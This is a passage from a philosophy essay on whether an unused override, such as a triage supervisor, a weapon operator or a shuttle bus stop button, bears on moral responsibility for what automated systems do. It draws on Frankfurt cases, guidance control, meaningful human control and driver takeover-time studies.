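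The answer may change if we ask what happens to the patient instead of what the program decides. Suppose each decision waits on the reviewer's screen for 30 seconds and takes effect unless she rejects it. When she reads a decision, judges it sound and lets it through, the patient's place in the queue has gone through two processes, the program's calculation and her review. It seems reasonable to hold both fixed when we test how responsive that outcome was, which gives 99. If decisions take effect at once and she reviews them an hour later, the patient may already be in treatment, and her review comes too late to be part of how he got there. Fischer has no general criterion for when two processes count as the same mechanism, and he would probably expect cases between these to stay unclear.

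This reasoning does not extend to the doctor at home. In a case where the program never pages, the doctor on the rota is only ready to act and contributes nothing that could belong to the actual sequence. The program's check for conflicting readings, however, runs in every case. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* distinguishes interveners who stand by ready to act from those who set up trip wires, and the paging rule is a trip wire. The rule belongs to the program, so the program's own responsiveness includes whether it pages at the right moments, but not the doctor's four corrections.

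A supervisor at her screen may also contribute nothing. If she is on the telephone when a decision comes through, she does not review it, and because the program does not page her, she is less useful than the sleeping doctor. After 30 seconds the decision takes effect, and the log records no intervention, just as it would if she had read the patient's chart and agreed.

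## Who has guidance control, the machine or the people behind it

A supervisor who never changes a decision usually plays no part in producing it, so the remaining candidates for guidance control are the machine and the people who built and deployed it. If Frankfurt is right, an unused override does not by itself take guidance control away from the machine. But the machine must also meet Fischer and Ravizza's two conditions, and it probably doesn't. The question then is whether the people behind the machine can have guidance control over what it does, even when none of them could have stopped it.

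### What the machine lacks

Guidance control requires a mechanism that responds to reasons, including moral ones, and that is the agent's own. The triage program, which moves 92 of 100 deteriorating patients up the queue, responds to some reasons, such as a fall in a patient's blood pressure. But suppose the department sent a patient home by mistake last night, so the staff owe it to her to see her quickly today. The program has no input for this, so her place in the queue stays the same. Part of owning a mechanism is having beliefs about how others may fairly react to what one does, and the program has none. It would still fail both conditions if the hospital had never appointed a supervisor.

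A program that reads the doctors' notes might well move this patient up, but it would be hard to say whether it recognises a moral reason or only imitates people who do. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, would call the first kind of program a moral agent and the second a minimal agent. A minimal agent has states such as beliefs and intentions, and can reason, decide and act on its own. A moral agent can also recognise moral reasons and act on them, an ability they call moral control, their more neutral name for guidance control. They adopt, as a working assumption, the usual view that autonomous machines are minimal agents. A minimal agent is exempt from blame, as a young child is, but it may still need to emulate moral control by behaving as if it responded to moral reasons.

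On their definition, an agent has a control gap if it exercises less causal control than the moral control it ought to have or emulate. How much it ought to have depends on the risk it poses to others. A drunk driver has a control gap because alcohol has weakened his ability to see reasons and act on them in time. A sober, careful driver who hits someone because the sun blinded her has no control gap, however terrible the accident. Machines may have to meet a stricter standard than people, since we forgive some human weaknesses that engineers could remove from a machine.

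A control gap can exist without causing any harm, in which case Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call it latent. They describe four ways to close one, which would look like this in the emergency department:

| Way to close the gap | Example |
|---|---|
| Make the machine a moral agent | Build a program that recognises what the staff owe to a patient |
| Give its operators meaningful control | Let a nurse who understands the program correct its decisions |
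| Add safety barriers | Prevent the program from ever moving a patient with chest pain down the queue |
| Restrict its circumstances | Use the program only for minor injuries |

An override is one way to give operators control. A gap in control depends partly on how the machine would behave in situations that have not arisen, so a supervisor who would intervene only in those situations helps to close the gap even when she does nothing.

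The duty to close the gap falls on the people whom Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call enablers, such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. Enablers who neglect this duty are to blame for the gap and indirectly to blame for any harm it leads to.

Other writers worry about responsibility gaps, in which blame seems appropriate for what a machine did but no person deserves it. Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that autonomous weapons leave nobody we could justly hold responsible for the deaths they cause, and that armies should therefore not use them. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that the idea of such gaps is incoherent. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and there can be a reason to do something only if doing it is possible. So wherever blame is fitting, it must be possible to blame someone.

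Someone who shares Sparrow's worry can agree that blame is not fitting where nobody deserves it, and still object to weapons that cause deaths for which nobody deserves blame. Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, divides the idea of a responsibility gap into epistemic responsibility gaps, which are difficulties in finding out who is to blame, and control misalignments, which are faulty distributions of control. This distinction is useful for overrides, because a log of who was on duty may help investigators identify the right person without giving that person any more control.

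### Supervised agency

In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) gives the power to intervene a larger role. He distinguishes kinds of agency by what an agent can do. A self-driving car pursues a goal in response to its surroundings and follows rules such as traffic laws. Because it does this under an authority who can stop it or take over, Nyholm calls its agency supervised and deferential. Like a small child, the car acts under supervision and lacks responsible agency, since it cannot discuss criticism of its driving, or defend or change what it does in reply.

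Nyholm's definition includes the supervisor's power, so the car has this kind of agency even on trips when nobody intervenes. To find the people responsible for a machine, he suggests asking, among other things, who can start it, take over or at least stop it. Frankfurt, by contrast, thought Black's power to take over was no reason to judge Jones differently.

Nyholm's own examples suggest, however, that the power to stop matters less than his definition implies. In one, parents watch their child play with its toys. In another, a parent tells the child to rake leaves and watches to check that it does this properly. The parents can step in in both cases, but Nyholm counts only the raking as something parent and child do together, because the parent set the goal. Similarly, people choose to send a car to the grocery store or a military robot to war, so he regards these machines as those people's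 collaborators.

He then describes an adult and a child robbing a bank. The adult had the idea and would give orders if necessary, while the child holds the gun and does most of the work. The adult is clearly responsible. We can change the story to test which feature matters. If the adult waits in a car with a dead phone and can't give orders, he is still responsible for the robbery he planned. If a passer-by could easily stop the child but had no part in the plan, we may blame her for standing by, but the robbery is not hers. Initiating the act seems to matter more than being able to stop it.

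Two accidents from 2016 show how responsibility can depend on who supervises the car. Google accepted part of the responsibility after one of its self-driving cars hit a bus. After a man died in a Tesla on autopilot, Tesla said that the customer is "always in control and responsible". Nyholm thinks it makes sense to hold the person in the car responsible if they actively supervise the driving, and the engineers if they monitor and update the cars. He does not settle how to divide responsibility when an owner chooses the destination and a company determines how the car gets there.

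Nyholm applies his account only to machines that people can stop or update, and accepts that genuine responsibility gaps may arise with machines beyond anyone's control. But he points out that being unable to predict a device is not an excuse, since someone who knowingly uses dangerous equipment that runs on a randomising program is responsible for the harm it does.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven observe that a person can be present, and even affect what happens, without being in control in any way that matters morally, as with an operator whose whole task is to press a button when a light comes on. They apply guidance control to people and machines together, rather than defining control by the power to stop the machine. They draw on philosophers who hold that human thinking extends beyond the brain into tools and surroundings. If a drone is part of the mechanism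 through which a commander acts, we can ask whether the whole mechanism responds to reasons and whether anyone owns it.

Responsiveness becomes the tracking condition, which requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A weapon's software tracks the presence of children at a target if it would report children when they were there and not otherwise. The system must also follow what the people behind it have reason to do, changing its behaviour if those reasons change.

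A system with a good record may still be tracking the wrong thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and classified new ones correctly. It was detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves, and would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Their test, like Fischer and Ravizza's, therefore depends on what the system would do in other situations. The test allows for a random element, provided that the system's responses are reliable enough for the purpose.

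The reasons need not be those of the person using the machine. A self-driving car should follow traffic rules as the public authorities define them, even if the driver interprets them differently. The reasons need not be good ones either. If a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack because it suits her, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the weapon as under meaningful human control, because it does what she wants and she is culpable for what it does.

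Ownership becomes the tracing condition. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand its capabilities and possible effects, and also that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. Suppose programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will use it carefully, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Between them they have the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, but the weapon is still outside meaningful human control because no single person has both.

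The condition is named for cases in which responsibility traces back to an earlier time. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash and still be responsible for it, because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to people who depend on machines. Airliners have collision avoidance systems that pilots normally obey in an emergency but can override. A pilot has a duty to check beforehand, or have others check, that the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do. If he neglects this and then cannot prevent a collision, he may be responsible for it. If he was not at fault, responsibility may trace back to the designers, who must make such checks possible.

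Neither condition requires anyone to be able to stop the machine while it acts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that control in the morally relevant sense does not have to come from someone close to the event in space or time. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) gives the example of an expert archer who sets up the shot, senses the wind and shoots during a lull. The archer has meaningful control of the shot, even though nobody can stop the arrow after its release.

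### The argument from guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not set out their reasoning as a formal argument, but we can reconstruct the part that concerns overrides:

1. Guidance control is all the control that responsibility requires.
2. Guidance control does not require the power to make something else happen instead.
3. A person can have guidance control over what a machine does, because the machine can be part of the mechanism through which the person acts.
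4. So a person can be responsible for what a machine does without having been able to intervene while it acted.

The first premise concerns only control. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, lists three other conditions that philosophers usually require for moral responsibility: the capacities of a responsible agent, some causal role in the outcome, and knowledge.

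The second premise comes from Frankfurt, and anyone who rejects his verdict on Jones will reject it. But the conclusion doesn't always depend on that verdict. A commander who launches a missile that she can't recall could have decided not to launch it. Even a defender of PAP can hold her responsible because of that earlier choice, just as most people hold the drunk driver responsible. The argument depends on Frankfurt only if the commander had no alternative at the launch either, for instance because a superior officer would have forced her to go ahead.

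The third premise is the most doubtful, since Fischer and Ravizza wrote about individual minds. In the driving lesson, Sally has the reasons, makes the decision and owns the mechanism. In a system of people and machines, these can belong to different people. Suppose a delivery drone avoids schools because a regulator required it to. The drone's operator understands how it works and accepts responsibility for it, but she has never thought about schools, and her reasons make no difference to this part of its route. The drone meets the tracking and tracing conditions, but neither the regulator nor the operator controls the route as Sally controls the car. We can say the drone is under human control, but it does not follow that any particular human has guidance control of it.

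One reply is that the regulator and the operator share control. Another is to strengthen the account by requiring the system to track the reasons of the same person its actions trace back to. The stronger version is closer to Fischer and Ravizza's account, but fewer machines would meet it.

The premise also treats the machine as part of a person's mechanism, not as another agent. If a commander orders a soldier to guard a bridge and the soldier shoots a prisoner, the soldier's own judgment comes between the order and the killing, so nobody would describe the soldier as part of the commander's decision-making. A drone fits that description better because it is at most a minimal agent. The premise would be harder to defend if machines became moral agents. Porter thinks this could happen in principle, and that such machines might then bear a small share of the responsibility.

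Unforeseen harm is another difficulty. In one of Porter's stories, Jacinta is travelling in her self-driving car when a child runs into the road. The trees cast striped shadows, and the car's sensors detect the child a few seconds late. The car prompts Jacinta to take over, but she has too little time, and the car hits the child. Porter extends guidance control to machines by requiring, among other things, that the machine's output respond to the person's reasons. Jacinta had an excellent reason to avoid the child, and the car did not respond to it in time.

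One failure need not show that the car is unresponsive, because moderately responsive people also fail sometimes. But if the car is slow to detect children in every street with striped shadows, it does not track Jacinta's reasons in those streets, even if it drives well everywhere else. The third premise is therefore most plausible when a machine does what someone intended and least plausible when it does something nobody foresaw. For unforeseen cases, Porter traces responsibility to the people who decided to delegate to the machine, both those who use it and those who designed and approved it, rather than relying on guidance control. They also deserve blame if they were negligent or if the purpose did not justify the risk.

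Porter reports a different view from the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, who holds that a person who delegates a task gives up guidance control, which he calls "controlling", but can keep regulative control, which he calls being "in control". He thinks regulative control is enough for the person to remain responsible. If he is right, a person's power to intervene is an important part of responsibility for machines, and Frankfurt's argument can't show that we may do without it. Porter replies that a person can have guidance control indirectly, through a computer system. But the car in her story did not respond to Jacinta in time, so Jacinta cannot have had even indirect guidance control of the collision.

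### How close to the attack a person must be

The dispute over weapons is largely about when a person must exercise control. As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report, Peter Asaro and Mary Ellen O'Connell hold that someone must always make a "near-time decision" to start each attack. Mark Roorda thinks NATO's targeting procedures can be enough. If commanders follow them, he argues, they will use autonomous weapons only where the weapons act as the commanders intend. If commanders ignore the procedures, responsibility for the result will trace back to that choice.

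Suppose a commander sends a drone at six in the morning to destroy a radar station. By the time it arrives at nine, a bus full of passengers has broken down beside the station. Asaro would want a person to decide at nine. On the tracking condition, the system is under control if the drone would treat the bus as a reason not to attack, or if the commander chose a place that no bus could reach. If neither is true, the system is out of control even though the commander followed the procedure.

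Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore agree with Roorda that control can come from a distance, but they do not agree that existing procedures guarantee it. They quote the lawyer Dan Saxon's list of what a general would have to judge before using such a weapon, including whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, how likely the enemy is to tamper with it, how well its operators are trained, and whether the staff could deactivate it immediately. A general who is required to assess all this may be unable to do so. In 2018 they also accepted the critics' view that the robots of the time could not track the relevant reasons on a changing battlefield, so they and Asaro reached the same verdict on those weapons.

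Other writers want humans to be able to intervene during the attack. According to Calvert's *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2025), Roff and Moyes require that timely intervention be possible, and Amoroso and Tamburrini think that a human must act as a fail-safe.

| View | What a person must do or be able to do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Roorda | Plan the attack and choose the weapon under set procedures | Before deployment |
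| Asaro and O'Connell | Decide to start each attack | Shortly before the attack |
| Roff and Moyes | Intervene if necessary | During the attack |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Understand the system and the responsibility that comes with it | At some point in its design or use |

Frankfurt's argument applies only to the power to intervene. An officer who starts each attack is in the loop and isn't an idle intervener, so a defender of control from a distance can't use the argument to dismiss Asaro's requirement.

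Some opponents of autonomous weapons would object to them even if someone were responsible for each death. They think it is wrong for a machine to control whether a person lives or dies, however well it tracks human reasons. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that select and attack people, according to *Meaningful human command* (2023).

### Whose reasons, and what kind

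In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) objects that the tracking condition is ambiguous because "reasons" can mean normative or motivating reasons. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of doing something. A motivating reason is what moves a person to act, usually a belief together with a desire. If Alida wrongly thinks it is going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take an umbrella but no normative one. Several writers who have tried to turn the tracking condition into design rules interpret "reasons" as intentions and plans. Veluwenkamp thinks this is a mistake, because a machine that followed people's intentions would also follow their errors.

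He returns to the theories behind guidance control. A drug addict acts on motivating reasons, since she wants the drug and believes taking it will satisfy her. If responding to those reasons were enough for control, she would be in control. She isn't, because she can't act on the good reasons she has to stop. If meaningful human control is plausible because of such theories, machines should track the good reasons people have.

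This creates a problem in the case of a commander who deliberately uses a weapon for an unlawful attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that the weapon tracks her wrong reasons and is therefore under control. On Veluwenkamp's reading, the facts count against the attack, so a weapon that carries it out is not tracking reasons at all. Yet the commander is plainly responsible, so it seems that a machine need not track normative reasons for someone to be responsible for what it does.

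Veluwenkamp's other objection concerns who is responsible. Some normative reasons are agent-neutral, which means that they apply to everyone in the same circumstances. Classical utilitarians think that all moral reasons are like this. If a child is in the road, that is a reason for the car to stop whether we think of the owner, the designer or the regulator. Veluwenkamp argues as follows:

1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a machine causes harm.
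2. The tracking condition is supposed to play an important part in this.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, no reason belongs to one person rather than another, so tracking reasons can't show who is responsible.
4. So the account is incompatible with the view that all reasons are agent-neutral.

A defender could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, but then an account of engineering would depend on rejecting a major family of moral theories. Returning to motivating reasons, which belong to particular people, would avoid the problem but disconnect the account from theories of responsibility. Veluwenkamp prefers to use only the tracing condition to determine who is responsible, and to treat tracking as a requirement on how the machine behaves.

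His proposal makes sense of the unlawful attack, because the commander understood what the weapon would do and knew that others could hold her to account. It also changes the argument from guidance control, whose third premise relied on Fischer and Ravizza's idea that responsibility depends on a mechanism that responds to reasons. If responsiveness no longer helps to decide who is responsible, the argument depends largely on the idea that people answer for what they knowingly set in motion, which philosophers who reject Frankfurt's argument can also accept.

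### Blame and prevention

Meaningful human control is meant to help prevent harm as well as identify someone to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven stress that the tracing condition also requires people who are able and motivated to prevent harm. An override may be important for prevention even when it is irrelevant to blame for a particular act, as the triage supervisor's override is for patients the program would miss.

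Her absence can also affect who is to blame if the program is too risky to run without her. On Veluwenkamp and Hindriks' account, the hospital would then be to blame for the control gap as soon as it dismissed her, even if no patient had yet come to harm. If the program missed a patient who then came to harm, the hospital would be indirectly to blame for that as well. So an override can affect blame for how people set a machine up even when it doesn't affect blame for what the machine did.

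Overrides work poorly for some machines, and there are other means of prevention. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists could still be under control if it had its own lane. Jacinta's power to take the wheel did not help the child, but a lower speed limit for self-driving cars on streets with parked cars might have. Most of these measures have to be in place before the machine starts to act.

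In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) develop this for AI agents, which plan and carry out long series of actions. Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of messages an hour. If she approved every reply, she would gain little by using it, and if she only looked at overall patterns from time to time, she would notice problems too late. They propose that she write down rules, values and limits in advance, along with conditions under which the agent must refer a message to her. Afterwards she inspects what it did and revises the instructions. They hold that because she had the chance to take precautions, she must answer for the agent's actions even if she was not at fault.

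This moves much of the control to the time before the agent acts, but the power to intervene remains. Baum and colleagues regard advance instructions, which specify when to intervene, as a complement to intervention. Similarly, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes an ideal in which an automated car tracks human reasons within the conditions it was designed for, and properly hands over control and responsibility when it leaves them.

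Both arrangements depend on the machine detecting when it needs a person. If the correspondence agent misclassifies a confidential message as routine, it will reply without consulting anyone, just as the triage program never pages the doctor when it is confidently wrong. The research leader may find the mistake in the log that evening and change the instructions for the next day, but only someone watching at the time could have stopped the reply.

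## Operators who do not use the override

An operator who is watching at the right moment may still do nothing. So far the operator has been in the position of Frankfurt's Black, in the background, and the machine has been in the position of Jones. When a machine does harm that its operator failed to stop, people also ask about the operator's conduct, which puts the operator in Jones's position. Whatever would have defeated an attempt to intervene, such as a broken wire or an alarm that came too late, then takes Black's place.

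The parallel is not exact, because Jones acts, while an operator who leaves the button alone omits to act. Many people who agree with Frankfurt that Jones is morally responsible for his act deny that people are responsible for similar omissions.

Suppose Ruth rides in a driverless shuttle bus on a university campus, and her only task is to press a stop button if the bus fails to brake. A man has fallen in the road ahead. The bus's software classifies him as a shadow, and the bus doesn't brake. Ruth sees him in plenty of time, but she doesn't press the button because she would have to fill in a form afterwards, and the bus hits him. She doesn't know that a wire behind the button has come loose, so the bus would have hit him even if she had pressed the button.

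### Sharks

Ruth's case resembles Sharks, a story by Fischer and Ravizza. John is walking along a beach when he sees a child drowning. He thinks he could save the child with little effort, but he is too lazy to try, and the child drowns. Unknown to John, sharks in the water would have eaten him before he reached the child.

Fischer holds that John is responsible for deciding not to help and for not trying, but not for failing to save the child. In *A challenge for Frankfurt-style compatibilists*, Swenson (2015) knew of nobody in the literature who claimed otherwise. By the same reasoning, Ruth is to blame for not pressing the button, but not for the man's injuries.

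Frankfurt argued that John's inability to save the child does not explain why he is not responsible in the original case. In Frankfurt's version there are no sharks, but if John had even begun to consider a rescue, an irresistible desire to do something else would have stopped him from thinking about it. John never considers a rescue, and Frankfurt holds him responsible for failing to save the child even though he could not have done so. Fischer and Ravizza once accepted the explanation Frankfurt rejects, which implies that responsibility for an omission requires an alternative even though responsibility for an act does not. Fischer later agreed with Frankfurt.

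Alison McIntyre drew the same contrast with a forest ranger who is too lazy to light a backfire against an advancing fire. If the fuel has leaked out of the ranger's truck and the matches are wet, the ranger does not seem responsible for failing to stop the fire. If the fuel and matches are fine, but a neurologist would have prevented the ranger from deciding to use them, the ranger does seem responsible.

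Fischer explains the difference without requiring alternatives, by extending guidance control to omissions. An omission has no obvious mechanism of its own, so he examines the mechanism behind what the agent did instead, which in John's case is walking on along the beach. He then applies the two tests that Sally passes in the driving lesson. In simplified form, the agent has guidance control of failing to prevent an outcome only if there is another way of moving such that:

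1. In some scenario, the agent's actual mechanism would lead the agent to move in that way for a reason.
2. Moving in that way would have changed the outcome, leaving aside any triggering event that did not actually occur.

When there are sharks in the water, John meets condition 1, since a large enough reward would presumably have got him into the sea. He fails condition 2, because the child would have drowned anyway. In Frankfurt's version he meets both conditions. The irresistible desire plays no part in how he came to walk on, so it doesn't count under condition 1. He meets condition 2 because he would have reached the child if he had swum out.

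Ruth is like John in the sharks case. She could have responded to a reason to press the button, but pressing it would have changed nothing. She has guidance control over her hand but not over the collision.

### Swenson's challenge

If sharks that never touch John can relieve him of responsibility, it is strange that Black, who never touches Jones, cannot relieve Jones of it. Swenson develops this thought into an argument that moves in small steps from Sharks to a story like Frankfurt's. Each of his stories has a counterpart involving Ruth's bus.

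| Story | What John does | What would have happened otherwise | Ruth's counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharks | Lets the child drown | Sharks in the water would have eaten him | The wire is already loose |
| Penned-in Sharks | Lets the child drown | An evil observer would have let the sharks out of a pen when John jumped in | A saboteur would have cut the wire as she reached for the button |
| Sloth | Lets the child drown | The observer, who monitors John's thoughts, would have given him an irresistible urge not to help | A device in her brain would have given her an irresistible urge not to press |
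| Hero | Saves the child | A kind observer would have given him an irresistible urge to help | She presses, and the device would have made her want to |

The argument runs as follows:

1. In Sharks, John is not responsible for failing to save the child.
2. If he is not responsible in Sharks, he is not responsible in Penned-in Sharks.
3. If he is not responsible in Penned-in Sharks, he is not responsible in Sloth.
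4. If he is not responsible for failing to save the child in Sloth, he is not responsible for saving the child in Hero.
5. So he is not responsible for saving the child in Hero.

Hero has the same structure as Frankfurt's story, so if the argument works, Jones is not responsible either. Anyone who wants to keep Frankfurt's verdict must find a difference between two neighbouring stories that matters to responsibility. Swenson doubts that there is one. He thinks it should not matter whether the sharks are loose or about to be released. Penned-in Sharks and Sloth differ mainly in whether the intervention would come before or after John's decision, and he finds it strange that timing alone should determine whether John is responsible.

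He also has a general reason for doubt. Fischer distinguishes factors that help bring an event about from factors that only make it inevitable. Black seems irrelevant because he only makes Jones's act inevitable. But the sharks also only make the child's death inevitable, so a follower of Frankfurt who says the sharks matter abandons the principle that made the verdict on Jones convincing.

*The Frankfurt Cases and Responsibility for Omissions* (Swenson 2016) examines several attempts to draw a line. Fischer and Ravizza reject premise 2. Their test ignores triggering events that did not occur, such as letting the sharks out, so John is responsible in Penned-in Sharks. Swenson answers that loose sharks would also have to notice John before attacking, which did not happen either. Fischer and Ravizza say that the sharks' noticing does not count because John's own jump would have caused it. But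 his jump would also have caused the observer to notice him. In the bus case, their line would make Ruth responsible for the injuries if a saboteur was ready to cut the wire, but not if the wire was already loose. The saboteur would deserve separate blame, but it is hard to see why Ruth should deserve more blame because the saboteur was there.

Randolph Clarke rejects premise 3. He holds that a person is responsible for omitting to do something only if they could have done it had they intended to. This gives the usual verdicts, since an intention to help would have achieved nothing in the case with the sharks but would have saved the child in Sloth. Swenson objects with a case in which Black will make Jones vote for candidate A, but only if Jones first forms an intention to vote for someone else. Jones votes for A on his own. Followers of Frankfurt will call him responsible for this vote,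 but on Clarke's condition he is not responsible for refraining from voting for B, because he could not have voted for B even if he had intended to. It is odd to hold someone responsible for voting for A but not for thereby refraining from voting for B.

One could also reverse the argument, starting from the verdict that Jones is responsible and concluding that John is responsible even in Sharks. Swenson grants that this is possible but trusts his judgment about Sharks more, because the story is more realistic and because he becomes less sure about Jones when he considers David Widerker's question of what Jones should have done instead. His last reason is that PAP is intuitive, but this will not persuade a follower of Frankfurt, who already thinks that PAP is false.

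Sharks is also relevant to the reply that it was at least up to Jones whether he acted on his own. John is responsible for not trying to save the child but not for the child's death, so perhaps Jones is likewise responsible only for killing Smith *on his own*. Capes and Swenson argue that omission cases support this reply to Frankfurt.

### Cova's reply

Cova (2017), in *Frankfurt-Style Cases and the Explanation Condition for Moral Responsibility*, answers Swenson with an argument of the same form that is plainly bad. In one story John rescues a child. In another he decides to rescue the child, but a lifeguard gets there first. The bad argument is that John is not responsible for saving the child in the second story, so he is not responsible in the first either, because the two stories do not differ in any way that matters. But they do differ, because in the second story John did not save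 anyone, and people can be responsible only for things they did.

Cova thinks that Sharks and Hero differ in the same way. John saves the child in Hero but not in Sharks. Cova denies, however, that John *fails* to save the child in Sharks, because failing to do something, in the sense of omitting it, requires an opportunity to do it. Cova promised to water his neighbour's plants and did not, so he failed to water them. A philosopher who died some years ago did not water them either, but it would be odd to say that he failed to. Since John never had an opportunity to save the child, he has no omission to be responsible for.

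This extends Cova's earlier suggestion that omissions depend on what was possible and acts do not. However, it does not settle whether John is responsible for the child's death in Sharks, rather than for an omission. Cova therefore adds a second principle, that a person can be responsible for an outcome only if their behaviour at least partly explains it. John's swimming explains why the child in Hero survived, but in Sharks the child would have drowned whatever John did.

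The second principle is more useful for operators. An act can explain an outcome by producing it, as a push explains a fall. An omission doesn't produce an outcome in that way, so the natural test is whether the omitted act would have made a difference. The swimmer in Hero and the operator with the dead button can therefore get different verdicts under one rule, without PAP or a special rule for omissions.

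Cova points out a flaw in the test. In Penned-in Sharks, John's laziness made no difference to the death because the observer would have released the sharks, and the observer made no difference because John was never going to swim. By the test, neither explains the death. Cova compares this to two bullets that enter a man's heart at the same instant. Either bullet was enough to kill him, so he would have died without the other, but it is absurd to conclude that neither explains his death. Cova was confident at the start of his paper that John is not responsible in Sharks, but by the end he was unsure.

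The same problem arises in the bus. If the university considered each fault separately, it would find that correcting that fault alone would not have prevented the collision, because Ruth was never going to press the button and the button's wire was loose. People still need to act. Ruth and whoever maintains the bus can each answer for their own fault, and those in charge of both can answer for running a bus that neither the operator nor the button would have stopped.

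### Four operators

Not every operator who leaves the button alone is like Ruth. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, report a proposal by Sterz and others that effective oversight requires an adequate understanding of the system, enough self-control to act on one's own judgment, the power to intervene, and intentions that fit the purpose of the oversight. An operator who lacks any one of these may also never press the button, and the record would look the same.

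| Operator | Had control over | Lacked control over | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive, with a working button | Pressing the button, and the collision | What the bus would do by itself | The right intention |
| Attentive, with a dead button | Pressing the button | The collision | Power to intervene |
| Warned too late | Almost nothing after the warning | The collision | Time, and so power |
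| Looking at a phone | Whether to watch, some time earlier | The collision, once it was too late to look up | Self-control |

If Ruth's button had worked, she would be responsible for the man's injuries on nearly every view. She decided for her own reasons and could have saved him by pressing it, so even a defender of PAP would have no reason to excuse her. She would have had control over the collision but not over the misreading of the man as a shadow, for which the engineers may be to blame.

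If the button is dead, the operator controls only whether she tries to stop the machine. Not pressing it shows the same lack of concern as it would if the button worked, and an employer could fairly dismiss her for it, but the most common view of Sharks implies that she is not responsible for the injuries. Other people have a duty to supply a working button, like the duty in Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act.

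An operator who gets half a second's warning is less to blame than Ruth, who made a bad decision. The operator has no time to decide anything, so they should not be blamed even for not trying. Chiodo and colleagues list late notification and too little reaction time as failures of the process, separate from human failures such as fatigue.

Whether a late warning excuses the operator depends on her job. If she may read a book until the alarm sounds, a late alarm takes away her only chance to intervene. If her job is to watch the road, she should not need the alarm, and its lateness excuses her only if watching would not have shown her the danger in time.

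The operator with the phone raises the problem of unintentional omissions. Clarke describes Sam, who promises to babysit and then forgets. A scientist would have kept Sam from remembering, but never has to. Clarke holds that Sam is responsible for forgetting, and therefore for not turning up. The philosopher Angela M. Smith describes a lifeguard who carelessly falls asleep on duty while a swimmer struggles. She argues that such omissions can reflect a person's judgments about what matters, and that this is enough for responsibility. A similar argument could apply to an operator who looks at her phone because she does not take the danger seriously.

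Otherwise we have to trace responsibility back to an earlier time, as we do with the drunk driver. The operator could have put the phone away before the trip, and she knew why she should. But Fischer's second condition applies to that earlier choice too. If the button did not work, the man would have been hurt even if she had been watching. In that case she is to blame for not watching, but is no more responsible for the injuries than Ruth is.

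Tracing also works less well when the operator made no clear choice. Someone who watches a reliable machine for hours may lose concentration without deciding to stop paying attention. If most people would lose concentration in that job, the earlier choice that matters may be the decision to assign a person to it.

### Whether drivers have time to take over

Whether an operator could have intervened depends partly on how many seconds of warning they had. The best evidence comes from drivers of automated cars. Researchers measure takeover time, usually from the car's request that the driver take over to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking.

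*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on such handovers. It cites an analysis of 520 cases from the literature in which the mean takeover time was 2.72 seconds, though study means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers, the mean was 1.14 seconds. Drivers respond faster when the danger is urgent and more slowly when they are busy with something else. Results from simulators can differ a good deal from those on the road.

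At 50 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 14 metres a second. A driver who needs 2.72 seconds to react travels 38 metres before she brakes. Hard braking, at 8 metres per second squared, takes another 12 metres, so she needs about 50 metres to stop. If she needed 19.79 seconds to react, she would travel 275 metres before braking.

Some cars allow far less time than this. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports real-vehicle tests in which two cars approached situations that their lane-keeping could not handle. One warned the driver an average of 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 7 metres in half a second. A driver who relied on the warning would have been in the same position as the operator with half a second's notice.

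Mean reaction times are a poor guide to whether a particular driver could have acted. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* tested 30 people in 18 simulated scenarios and found a mean reaction time of 3.12 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.62. If the times followed a bell curve, a limit of 3.12 seconds would be too short half the time, and a limit of 4.4 seconds would be too short about one time in forty. Liang and colleagues report that the distribution is usually lopsided, with a long tail of slow responses, so a limit based on the mean is too short for many drivers and far too short for some.

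A longer warning helps only up to a point. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes a study in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds of warning but most safely with seven. Liang and colleagues find that results get worse again when warnings are very long. They propose that cars predict how long the driver will need and add a margin.

Most of these experiments begin with a request, whereas an operator like Ruth is supposed to act without one. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. They excluded planned actions such as turns and lane changes, which left 6,206 cases. In 65.6 percent of the cases where the driver braked or steered, the driver began to do so before the system switched off, so people who supervise a car evidently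 do step in, often while the system is still on.

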